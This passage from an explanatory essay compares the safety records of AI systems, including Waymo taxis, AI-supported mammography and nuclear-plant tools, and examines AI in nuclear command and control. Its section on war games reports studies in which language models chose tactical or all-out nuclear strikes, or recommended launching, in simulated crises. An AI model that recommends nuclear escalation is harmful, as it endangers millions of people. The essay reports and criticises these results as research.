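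The best argument for identical copies is that a correction, like a mistake, reaches all of them. When Waymo corrects its software, thousands of cars are updated remotely within days, whereas a human driver who learns to stop for a school bus improves no one else's driving. Operators trained separately at a thousand plants will repeat each other's mistakes for decades.

However, the correction has to exist and work. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars were still passing its buses after the company had updated the cars. At the end of November 2026, Waymo had two new recalls open, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The advantage also depends on the first failure coming well before the others. If a new fault causes an accident at one of 1,000 reactors on Monday and the company can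 update the rest by Tuesday, the other 999 benefit, but if a shared trigger causes the fault at all of them on Monday, the update comes too late for every plant.

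## What safety records show so far

The reactor's figures are invented, but a few real systems have now run long enough, with and without AI, for people to count and compare the accidents. The most careful counts come from driverless taxis and breast screening. Aviation has a longer record with automatic protections that contain no AI. Nuclear plants have begun to use AI, but there is almost no safety data on it yet.

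### Driverless taxis and injuries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, the five areas where it has driven most. The counts in this table are calculated from the crash reductions it publishes.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
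|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or a death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to anyone involved, including people outside the Waymo car. The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 for human drivers. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

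The human crash rate comes from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo weights this rate towards the areas where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. It also raises the human injury rate, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, while a driverless car company has to report nearly all of its own.

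Both adjustments probably make Waymo look better, but without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The airbag comparison, which has no such correction, shows an 82% reduction. The weighting matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.49 in Los Angeles. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. If the true human rate there were half Waymo's estimate, the overall reduction would still be about three quarters.

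Another objection is that the average driver is a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that tested part of this objection using insurance claims from 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars, so newer cars explain very little of the gap. Researchers can't make the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

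The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. It pools many versions of the software, so a recent version could be less safe than the average.

Waymo's own staff produced most of this evidence, but they published the method in peer-reviewed journals and released the data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the first of these studies, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than with human drivers. A later study, covering 56.7 million miles, compared crashes by type and found the largest reduction at intersections.

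The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Its researchers reviewed the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, and judged that a human driver would probably have reported only 22% of the 736 relevant crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same places. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes, which is almost identical to Waymo's own figure. The figure for all reportable crashes varies a lot between cities, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

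None of this carries over to other driverless cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared two companies' driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, but Cruise's crashed significantly more often. Cruise had permission to carry passengers in the city. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path.

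The record is also a rate per mile, so total crashes could still rise if the cars add enough driving. At Waymo's current rate, injury crashes would rise overall only if its cars drove more than about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. That seems unlikely for people who would otherwise have driven or taken a taxi, but for someone who would have taken the train, every mile in a Waymo adds some risk.

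### Why the same miles show little about deaths

On American roads, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. Over Waymo's distance, human drivers would therefore be expected to cause about

271.3 million × 1.2 / 100 million ≈ 3.3 deaths

This estimate is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Counting vehicles involved in fatal crashes, which is closer to Waymo's method, would put it nearer five.

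Chance has a large effect on a number this small. Cars as deadly as human drivers would cause between zero and seven deaths over that distance 98% of the time. Cars half as deadly would cause between zero and four 97% of the time. Two deaths, for example, would be consistent with either death rate. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough to judge their death rate.

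By the 3/*p* rule, showing with 95% confidence that a car is no deadlier than a human driver takes about 250 million miles without a death. A car five times as safe as a person would have only about an even chance of driving that far without one. Injury crashes are more frequent, so comparing them takes fewer miles. About 1,024 were expected and 183 were observed, a difference that chance cannot explain. Waymo applied the same reasoning to minor crashes in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), treating 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board as enough to detect fairly large differences.

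Crashes that seriously injure or kill someone are the most useful evidence about deaths. Even allowing for chance, 3 such crashes instead of 58 means a reduction of at least 85%. Similar crashes cause serious injuries and deaths, so it would be odd for deaths to rise while serious injuries fell that far. That could happen if the software's rare crashes were very severe, for example because it failed to brake at all. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the company ran the simulation itself and included only crashes that human drivers caused, so the results don't cover crashes that only software would cause.

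Miles driven are the wrong measure of the risk of a catastrophe that begins with a fault in every car at once. Three thousand cars running the same software for a day provide 3,000 car-days of evidence about ordinary crashes, but only one day of evidence about a fault that affects them all at once. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. If a disastrous shared fault occurred once in 20 years on average, there would be a 74% chance of seeing none in the service's first six years. The fleet-wide stoppages of 2025 and 2026 did little harm, but they are strong evidence that shared faults can reach the road.

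### Breast screening and a formal test of "no worse"

Waymo's comparison is observational, so it depends on how comparable the human benchmark is. A randomised trial avoids that problem by assigning the AI at random. The largest such trial in this field is MASAI, which ran in Sweden's breast-screening programme. It assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022.

In the comparison group of Lund University's trial, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal practice. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Mammograms that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with the top score of 10 went to two. The university says radiologists who read mammograms are in short supply.

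The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. This rate is a good measure of safety because a system that finds more cancers in total could still miss more of the dangerous ones.

An ordinary trial asks whether a new method is better than the old one. If it finds no significant difference, that doesn't show that the two are equally good, because a very small trial finds no significant difference between almost any two things. A non-inferiority trial reverses the burden of proof. The researchers choose a margin in advance, start from the assumption that the new method is worse by at least that much, and see whether the data rule it out. MASAI's margin was 20%, so the AI group passed only if the whole confidence interval for

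interval cancers with AI / interval cancers without AI

lay below 1.20.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening therefore narrowly passed the trial's non-inferiority test. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Per million women screened, the result is compatible with anything from about 620 fewer interval cancers to about 320 more.

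Setting the margin means judging how much extra harm is worth accepting for the AI's other benefits. A 20% margin allows up to about 350 extra interval cancers per million women. Here the other benefits were substantial. Sánchez reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening, compared with 5.0 without it, and that the number of readings fell by 44%. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

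It is still unclear how much women benefit from the extra cancers found with AI. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but led to only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The next round of screening may have caught many of the extra cancers, and treating those earlier may help. Others may be slow-growing cancers that would never have made the woman ill, so finding them leads to needless treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial did not include deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis as outcomes.

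The researchers checked for harm before the study ended. They decided in advance that screening in the AI group had to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. After the first 80,033 women, it had found 6.1 per 1,000, against 5.1 in the comparison group. Screening finds cancers often enough for an early check like this to reveal a problem.

This method would not work for the reactor's explosions because they are too rare. MASAI compared about 175 interval cancers. At one explosion every 10,000 reactor-years, it would take 1.75 million reactor-years to record that many explosions. The harm in the trial also affected one patient at a time, so the trial gives little information about a fault that makes the AI misread every image from a new type of scanner. The radiologists who still look at each image would have a chance to notice such a fault.

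The other difficulty is that the software changes. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of a product called Transpara. A Norwegian study of old mammograms, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, compared it with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version was therefore no worse on past images, which is reassuring but weaker evidence than a second trial would provide. MASAI also did not test whether radiologists keep their skill when the AI is switched off, which was a concern in the colonoscopy studies.

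Most medical AI has no comparable record. Sánchez describes an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its results. It met the FDA's targets in a trial of 900 people, which shows that it is good enough for its purpose but not whether patients do better or worse than they did before. He also cites a check on a sepsis-warning model that hospitals were already using. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

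### Collision avoidance in aircraft

For decades, aircraft have carried automatic collision protection that uses no machine learning. The F-16's automatic pull-up system, which saved the unconscious student pilot over Arizona, went into service in 2014, and the US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Before that, about three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths happened when pilots flew working aircraft into the ground.

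There was no comparison group, but each rescue is convincing by itself because the flight recorder shows an aircraft heading for the ground and the system turning it away. The task is also unusually clear, since the system must detect only one danger and perform only one manoeuvre.

Airliners use a different system, TCAS, to avoid mid-air collisions. It uses radio signals from other aircraft to calculate whether two planes are on course to collide, then tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. It works independently of air traffic control, so it is a good example of an added protective layer.

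In July 2002 that independence contributed to a collision between a Russian airliner and a cargo jet over Überlingen, in southern Germany, which killed all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The Russian crew received a TCAS instruction to climb and the cargo crew received one to descend, but an overloaded controller had told the Russian crew to descend. They obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The TCAS instructions were correct, but the rules had not made it clear enough whether crews should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. International regulators later told pilots to follow TCAS.

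TCAS is also limited by its narrow task. It stops issuing commands to climb or descend when an aircraft is close to the ground, where following them could cause a crash. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington at about 300 feet, too low for TCAS to issue these commands, and 67 people were killed.

These cases support the view that automation can make a dangerous activity safer. They are weak evidence about AI, because both systems follow rules that engineers can read. Research on TCAS's successors may be more relevant. One version for drones chooses its advice from an enormous table that engineers calculated in advance, and researchers have replaced the table with neural networks. The networks are small enough that researchers have proved some facts about how they behave. The table defines the right answer in each situation, and few uses of AI have such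 a complete reference.

Aviation regulators are allowing machine learning gradually. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them, and left guidance on more autonomous systems for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap from the same year also favours starting with low-risk uses. It treats networks that stay fixed after training separately from those that keep learning in service, because a network that keeps learning would soon differ from the version that was approved. This approach is slow, but it lets regulators gather a safety record for each use before a riskier one begins.

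### AI in nuclear plants

American nuclear plants took up AI quickly in 2026, so they might seem to offer the most direct evidence about the reactor. Suppliers offered AI for nearly all of the country's 94 reactors that year, and plants accepted it for most of them, according to an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

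The plants accepted AI mostly for help with paperwork. A nuclear plant has to document how it responds to every problem, even a crack in the pavement. Atomic Canyon's assistant, NIVA, uses regulations and industry guidance to answer questions, and searches for earlier incidents similar to a current one. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that the company trained the underlying search models on more than 53 million pages of data from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Constellation, which operates 21 reactors, was among the early users during a six-month pilot. According to IEEE Spectrum, NIVA and its main competitor give their results to people and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

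A good safety record in document search would provide very little evidence about safety in reactor control, because the two jobs have different inputs, deadlines and ways of failing. If the search tool NIVA finds the wrong page, an engineer loses time or, at worst, relies on an outdated procedure, an error that other checks may catch. A controller that withdraws the wrong control rod affects the reactor within seconds.

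Even a year without accidents would be very weak evidence that AI is safe in nuclear plants. The NRC's long-standing goal is that serious damage to a reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. At exactly that rate, 94 reactors would have about 0.009 such accidents a year on average. If AI made these accidents ten times as likely, there would still be a 91% chance of seeing none in a year.

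A plant could easily collect a more informative measure by recording how often the assistant misses a relevant incident that an experienced engineer would have found, and comparing that with the old keyword search. Suppliers tend to publish other numbers. According to Communications of the ACM, the Diablo Canyon plant in California installed an earlier Atomic Canyon tool to cut search times from hours to seconds. Cipher News' *Nuclear AI* reports, citing the US Energy Department, that AI tools from another company saved millions of dollars per reactor each year at two Constellation plants.

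Regulators have mostly applied their existing rules. An American plant can make a change without the NRC's prior approval only if the change passes a set of tests. Otherwise the plant has to apply for a change to its licence. Among other things, the change must not cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of a known accident, or create the possibility of a new type of accident. These two tests come close to two of the meanings of "at least as safe" from the first section. It would be hard to show that an AI controller passes the second, because nobody can list all the ways it might fail. In Britain, the operator must make a safety case and show that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Canada likewise expects an operator to show that a system with AI in it still meets the requirements of its licence.

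In September 2024 the three countries' regulators published joint principles for AI. They recommend judging each use by how much harm a failure could cause and how much the AI can do on its own, so a search tool needs far less evidence than a controller. Craig Primer, who leads research on the subject at Idaho National Laboratory, said in the Reuters Events article *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* that the industry should limit what AI may control by itself and keep people involved where the consequences could be serious.

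That distinction will matter more as developers move towards control. Patel (2026) reports in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that in September 2026 engineers at Purdue University became the first in the United States to adjust a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time. Purdue's teaching and research reactor produces about 10 kilowatts of heat, hundreds of thousands of times less than a large power station, so it is a poor guide to what happens at full size. The US Energy Department is working with Microsoft on AI to automate reactor control (Larson, 2026, *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*). The Chinese Academy of Sciences has announced a system meant to control reactors from design to decommissioning. Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, objects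 that opaque language models conflict with the transparency that nuclear safety demands. None of these projects has a safety record at a commercial plant yet.

### Why some systems have a record and others do not

The amount of evidence depends more on how often the harm occurs than on how long a system has run. This table shows roughly how many harmful events each comparison is based on.

| System | Harm | Events available to compare | What the record supports |
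|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Injury crashes | about 1,024 expected, 183 observed | Much safer than the average driver on city streets |
| Waymo | Deaths | about 3 expected | Probably safer, but the count cannot show it |
| MASAI | Interval cancers | about 175 in both groups | No more than 18% worse, possibly better |
| F-16 pull-up | Crashes into the ground | more than 10 prevented | A large benefit from automation without AI |
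| AI in nuclear plants | Core damage | fewer than 0.01 expected a year | Nothing about reactor control |

The successful systems also have fairly narrow tasks. Driving is the hardest of them, and Waymo made it easier by choosing its cities, mapping them and, for most of its history, avoiding freeways. In all of these cases, people had measured how well the old system worked before introducing the new one. Police had recorded human crashes for decades, and Sweden already had figures on how many cancers its screening missed.

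Keeping a safeguard besides the AI probably also helped. A radiologist reads each mammogram, and a Waymo can usually stop or ask a person for guidance. But nobody has run the same systems without these safeguards, so the evidence can't show how much of the safety came from them and how much from the quality of the AI.

The public records are also somewhat selective, because Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and a company with worse results has less reason to. American companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any company except Waymo. Requiring companies to report their miles along with their crashes would be an easy fix and would let outsiders check every driverless fleet's record.

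## Nuclear command and control

As far as anyone knows, no country has ever launched a nuclear weapon by mistake, so there are no accidental launches to compare. Because a single mistaken launch could kill millions of people, an AI-assisted command system would have to be at least as safe as the same system without AI from its first day of use, when there would be almost no record to prove it.

### From a warning to an order

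Nuclear command and control is the system through which a national leader directs nuclear weapons. When there may be an attack, the work runs through five steps:

1. Satellites and radars detect what may be missiles.
2. Computers and analysts judge whether the missiles are real and where they are heading.
3. Military advisers explain the threat to the leader and offer options.
4. The leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons.
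5. Officers pass the order down to the crews who launch them.

The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems supporting these steps, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* by the retired general Jack Shanahan (2025).

Most proposals for AI concern the first three steps. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. The Pentagon has since announced plans for AI that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data and finds connections that analysts might miss. AI could also compare a launch's heat signature with those of known missiles, or detect that a sensor is faulty.

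It is hard to establish how much of this is in use. The security scholar Herbert Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the public does not know how any country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that in June 2026 nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" to other uses at the Pentagon. But in September 2026 the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) warned in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise.

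These accounts can all be true, because AI in ordinary intelligence work also affects the information that reaches the leader. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know AI has shaped the reports they read. AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war without being connected to nuclear command. Lin imagines an AI authorized to attack satellites by non-nuclear means. If the enemy also relies on those satellites for its nuclear forces, it may conclude that a much larger attack has begun.

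Governments' promises have mostly been about the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of such decisions. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers) notes that the American and Chinese presidents affirmed this principle together in November 2024, and that a US defence act for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop.

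These promises rule out the scenario people fear most, but they don't restrict the use of AI in the steps before the decision. Lin describes a chain of command in which AI does everything from reading the sensors to recommending a response with high confidence. A human leader still makes the decision, so the system technically complies with the promise. But the leader knows nothing about the attack except what the AI has supplied, and automation bias makes the recommendation even harder to reject.

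### Why there is no safe state

A false alarm at the reactor wastes a batch of product, so engineers can set it to shut down whenever there is doubt. In a nuclear warning system, both kinds of error can be disastrous. If the system reports an attack that isn't happening, the leader may start a nuclear war. If it misses a real attack, the country may lose many of its weapons, and perhaps its leaders, before it can respond. Requiring more evidence before a warning makes false alarms rarer but missed attacks more common. Better AI might reduce both, but when the evidence is unclear, no automatic device can switch to a state that is safe whether or not the attack is real.

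Doing nothing is the closest thing to a safe state, but how safe it is depends on the country's weapons. An enemy knows where missile silos are, so a leader may feel pressure to fire the missiles in them on warning, before enemy warheads arrive. Submarines are much harder to find, so a leader who relies on them can wait. Lin points out that a country without silo missiles would have no need to launch them on warning, though he takes no position on whether to give them up. Giving up silo missiles would probably do more to prevent a mistaken launch than any improvement in software, because leaders would have one less reason to hurry. Lin and Shanahan both warn that AI might help an enemy locate submarines, which would make waiting more dangerous.

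Under a policy of launch on warning, an American president could have less than 20 minutes to decide whether to launch, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Detection, analysis and advice also have to happen while the missiles are in flight. In other crises, leaders may have days or weeks.

Data is also scarce, more so for some steps than others. Countries regularly test missiles and launch space rockets, so software that recognises launches has real examples to learn from. Judging what a launch means, however, depends on politics as well as physics. Shanahan notes that countries have used nuclear weapons in war only twice and have seriously considered using them in few crises, so a language model has to learn mostly from theory and war games.

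The rarity of attacks also limits what a better detector can achieve. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. The warning system detects every real attack, but also raises one convincing false alarm every ten years. The chance that a convincing alarm is real is then

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1%

If about 1% of alarms are real and AI removes nine in ten of the false ones, about 91% of the remaining alarms are still false. Officers who hardly ever see a false alarm may come to believe every warning. An alarm is more likely to be real during a crisis, because an attack is more likely then, but that is also when a mistake would be most likely to start a war.

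### Petrov, a training tape and the Patriot

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm (Irregular Warfare Center). Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that when people speak of keeping a human in the loop, they presumably imagine someone like Petrov.

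Petrov had reasons for doubt that did not come from the satellites. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The case shows the value of a layer that uses different evidence. It does not prove that only a human could have got it right, because a programmer could have written rules for all of these reasons. It is also weak evidence of how often officers in general would get it right. Petrov later said that he had never been certain, and that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack.

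Four years earlier, somebody had loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer, and the screens showed a large Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic tape contains everything a real attack would produce. Officers found the mistake by checking directly with the radar and satellite stations. An AI with its own connection to those stations might have found it too, but a second AI reading data from the same computer would have failed along with the first.

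Operators of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, can have even less time. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and had received no signal identifying it as friendly. The unit's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

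The Patriot used conventional software, and both units had people supervising it. But the army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, so they were a weak check on its mistakes. Holding fire was also dangerous, because Iraq was firing ballistic missiles at the same troops. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in an area with some 60 Patriot units, which created millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Nuclear warnings are far rarer, but a leader with only minutes to decide may depend just as heavily on the machine.

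### A limit of 1 in 10 million a year

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that a promise of human control is the wrong kind of rule because it does not set a required level of safety. They propose that countries agree that AI in nuclear command should not increase the risk of nuclear weapon use, and then set measurable limits, such as keeping the chance of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year.

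The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. American rules used to specify what safety equipment a plant needed, without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced such calculations, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expanded them after the accident at Three Mile Island. By 1986 the NRC had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. The NRC explains this kind of rule with the example of a skydiver, whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically.

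A limit on the outcome also suits nuclear command, because countries will use AI in different ways and any list of required safeguards would soon be out of date. Saltini and Pan propose a limit ten times as strict as the NRC's benchmark for a reactor, but they offer it only as an example and do not derive it.

An AI-assisted system can be at least as safe as the same system without AI and still exceed the proposed risk limit of 1 in 10 million a year. For example, if the risk without AI is 1 in 10,000 a year, AI could halve it and the result would still be 500 times the limit. A system can also stay within the limit while being less safe than it was without AI, as it would if AI multiplied a risk of 1 in a billion a year by 50.

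To check a system against the limit, Saltini and Pan would use an event tree, which starts with one event and gives a probability to each way it could develop. Their example starts with an AI hallucinating a threat, meaning that it confidently reports something false. They give no probabilities, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the AI produces one false threat report a year. Automatic checks pass 1 in 1,000 such reports, operators pass 1 in 100 of those they receive, and leaders order a launch on 1 in 100 of those that reach them. The chance of an accidental launch in a year is

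1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

or 1 in 10 million, which is exactly at the limit and leaves no margin.

| Change to the system | Chance of an accidental launch in a year | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million | At the limit |
| Operators pass 1 report in 10 | 1 in 1 million | 10 times too high |
| Operators pass 1 in 10, but false reports are ten times rarer | 1 in 10 million | At the limit |
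| Leaders act on half of the reports that operators pass | 1 in 200,000 | 50 times too high |
| 1 false report in 100,000 deceives everyone | About 1 in 99,000 | About 100 times too high |

A tenfold rise in the operators' errors is enough to break the limit, even if the leader still makes the decision and every promise of human control is kept. Such a rise is plausible if operators start to trust the AI or have less time to check it. Better AI could offset the rise by producing fewer false reports.

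The last two rows concern independence. Leaders receive reports that operators have already approved, so they may be much less sceptical than a rate of 1 in 100 implies. The calculation is even less reliable for a report like the one produced by the 1979 training tape, which looks right to everyone who relies on the same computer.

The tree also leaves out missed attacks. A country could meet the limit by ignoring every warning, which no nuclear power would accept. A full assessment would need a second tree that starts with a real attack, and a judgement about how to weigh one type of error against the other.

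### Whether anyone can know these probabilities

Tests can measure some of the numbers. By the 3/*p* rule, about 3,000 realistic false reports without a failure would support the figure for the automatic checks, and about 300 would support the figure for the operators. But operators may suspect that they are in a drill, and leaders seldom take part in drills. Nobody can measure how a president would react to a convincing warning of a nuclear attack.

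History gives only a weak check on the total. There has been no accidental launch in about 80 years, which implies, with 95% confidence, that the chance was below roughly 1 in 27 a year. Confirming the proposed limit this way would take 30 million years without an accidental launch.

Past false alarms suggest that the invented figures are too optimistic. In the tree, a false report gets past the automatic checks once in 1,000 years. But there are two known cases in less than 50 years, in 1979 and 1983, when false alarms reached human officers. If false reports reach operators once in 25 years, and operators and leaders perform as well as in the tree, the chance of an accidental launch is 1 in 250,000 a year, which is 40 times the limit. The true rate of false reports could be lower, because modern equipment may be better, or higher, because governments may have kept other false alarms secret.

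Saltini and Pan share many of these doubts. They say this kind of analysis accounts poorly for human behaviour, organisations and safety culture, which is why the NRC still requires defence in depth. They also accept that countries may find they cannot confidently calculate the risk, or that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the effort would still be worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control are not enough.

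Even rough event trees can show which step matters most and how much harm a shared failure could do. They cannot show that a system meets a limit of 1 in 10 million a year because, as with a newly certified airliner, even a small chance that the analysis is wrong adds more risk than the analysis estimates. For example, a 1% chance that the true risk is 1 in 1,000 a year contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, which is a hundred times the limit.

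### Language models in war games

Military advisers might also ask a language model for options. Three studies published in 2026 tested what such models choose or recommend in imaginary crises, with very different results.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players simultaneously chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because a model chose it and twice because the game randomly made a player's action more extreme to imitate an accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up.

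Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint. They asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the country and the wording. Each model answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

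Part of the gap comes from how the studies count nuclear use. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players each making a decision every turn. Even if each decision had only a 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The set-up probably explains much of the rest, because Payne's models were competing to win. Deadlines made a large difference for GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one.

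*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a scenario designed to make launching as attractive as possible. The models advised a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so a launch always won the game. The prompt said the country's leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians. Five of the models launched in most runs, whatever the language. By contrast, when its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the English prompt also specified the reasoning language, the model launched in 93% of runs with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese.

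None of these studies estimates how often a model would cause a nuclear war. Payne's countries and victory conditions are artificial, and Touchent ran each condition only 30 times. Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that had no correct answers, and they did not compare the models with human experts. When a small check allowed the models to reject all the listed options, they did so in 19% of escalation questions. All three studies used models that companies have since replaced, and none tested how a model's advice would affect a real leader.

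Jensen and colleagues' study gives good reason to distrust any single test. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of escalation prompts, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An event tree could still be used if this variation were random with known odds, like the roll of a die. The greater difficulty is that the odds change with the deadline, the country and even the language. A tester would have to know how advisers will phrase their questions in a crisis that nobody has yet imagined.

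### Careful uses and fail-safe reviews

One argument for using some AI in nuclear command is that the systems without it are not very safe. In 1979, people loaded a training tape that caused a false alarm, and faulty equipment has caused others. Shanahan accepts that AI could make early warning more consistent, help to verify arms control agreements, and make warheads safer and more secure. But he thinks the risks of much faster decisions, or of less human involvement in them, probably outweigh the benefits.

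Lin offers six signs that a use is less risky:

- Mistakes do little harm.
- Companies already do something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- There is a known right answer to compare it with.
- The rest of the system works without the AI.
- Something independent can limit the worst consequences.

Predicting which missile parts will soon wear out meets most of these conditions, while recommending within minutes how to respond to an attack meets almost none. Early warning falls in between. Test launches provide known answers to check the system against, but the stakes are high and there is little time for review. Lin also suggests using AI to help control who gets access to nuclear weapons, with people reviewing the cases it flags.

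AI could also give leaders more time. If it cuts the analysis of a warning from six minutes to two, the leader gains four minutes to question the result. The benefit disappears if the military uses those minutes to act sooner. In 2025 the head of US Strategic Command told senators that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping AI subordinate to humans.

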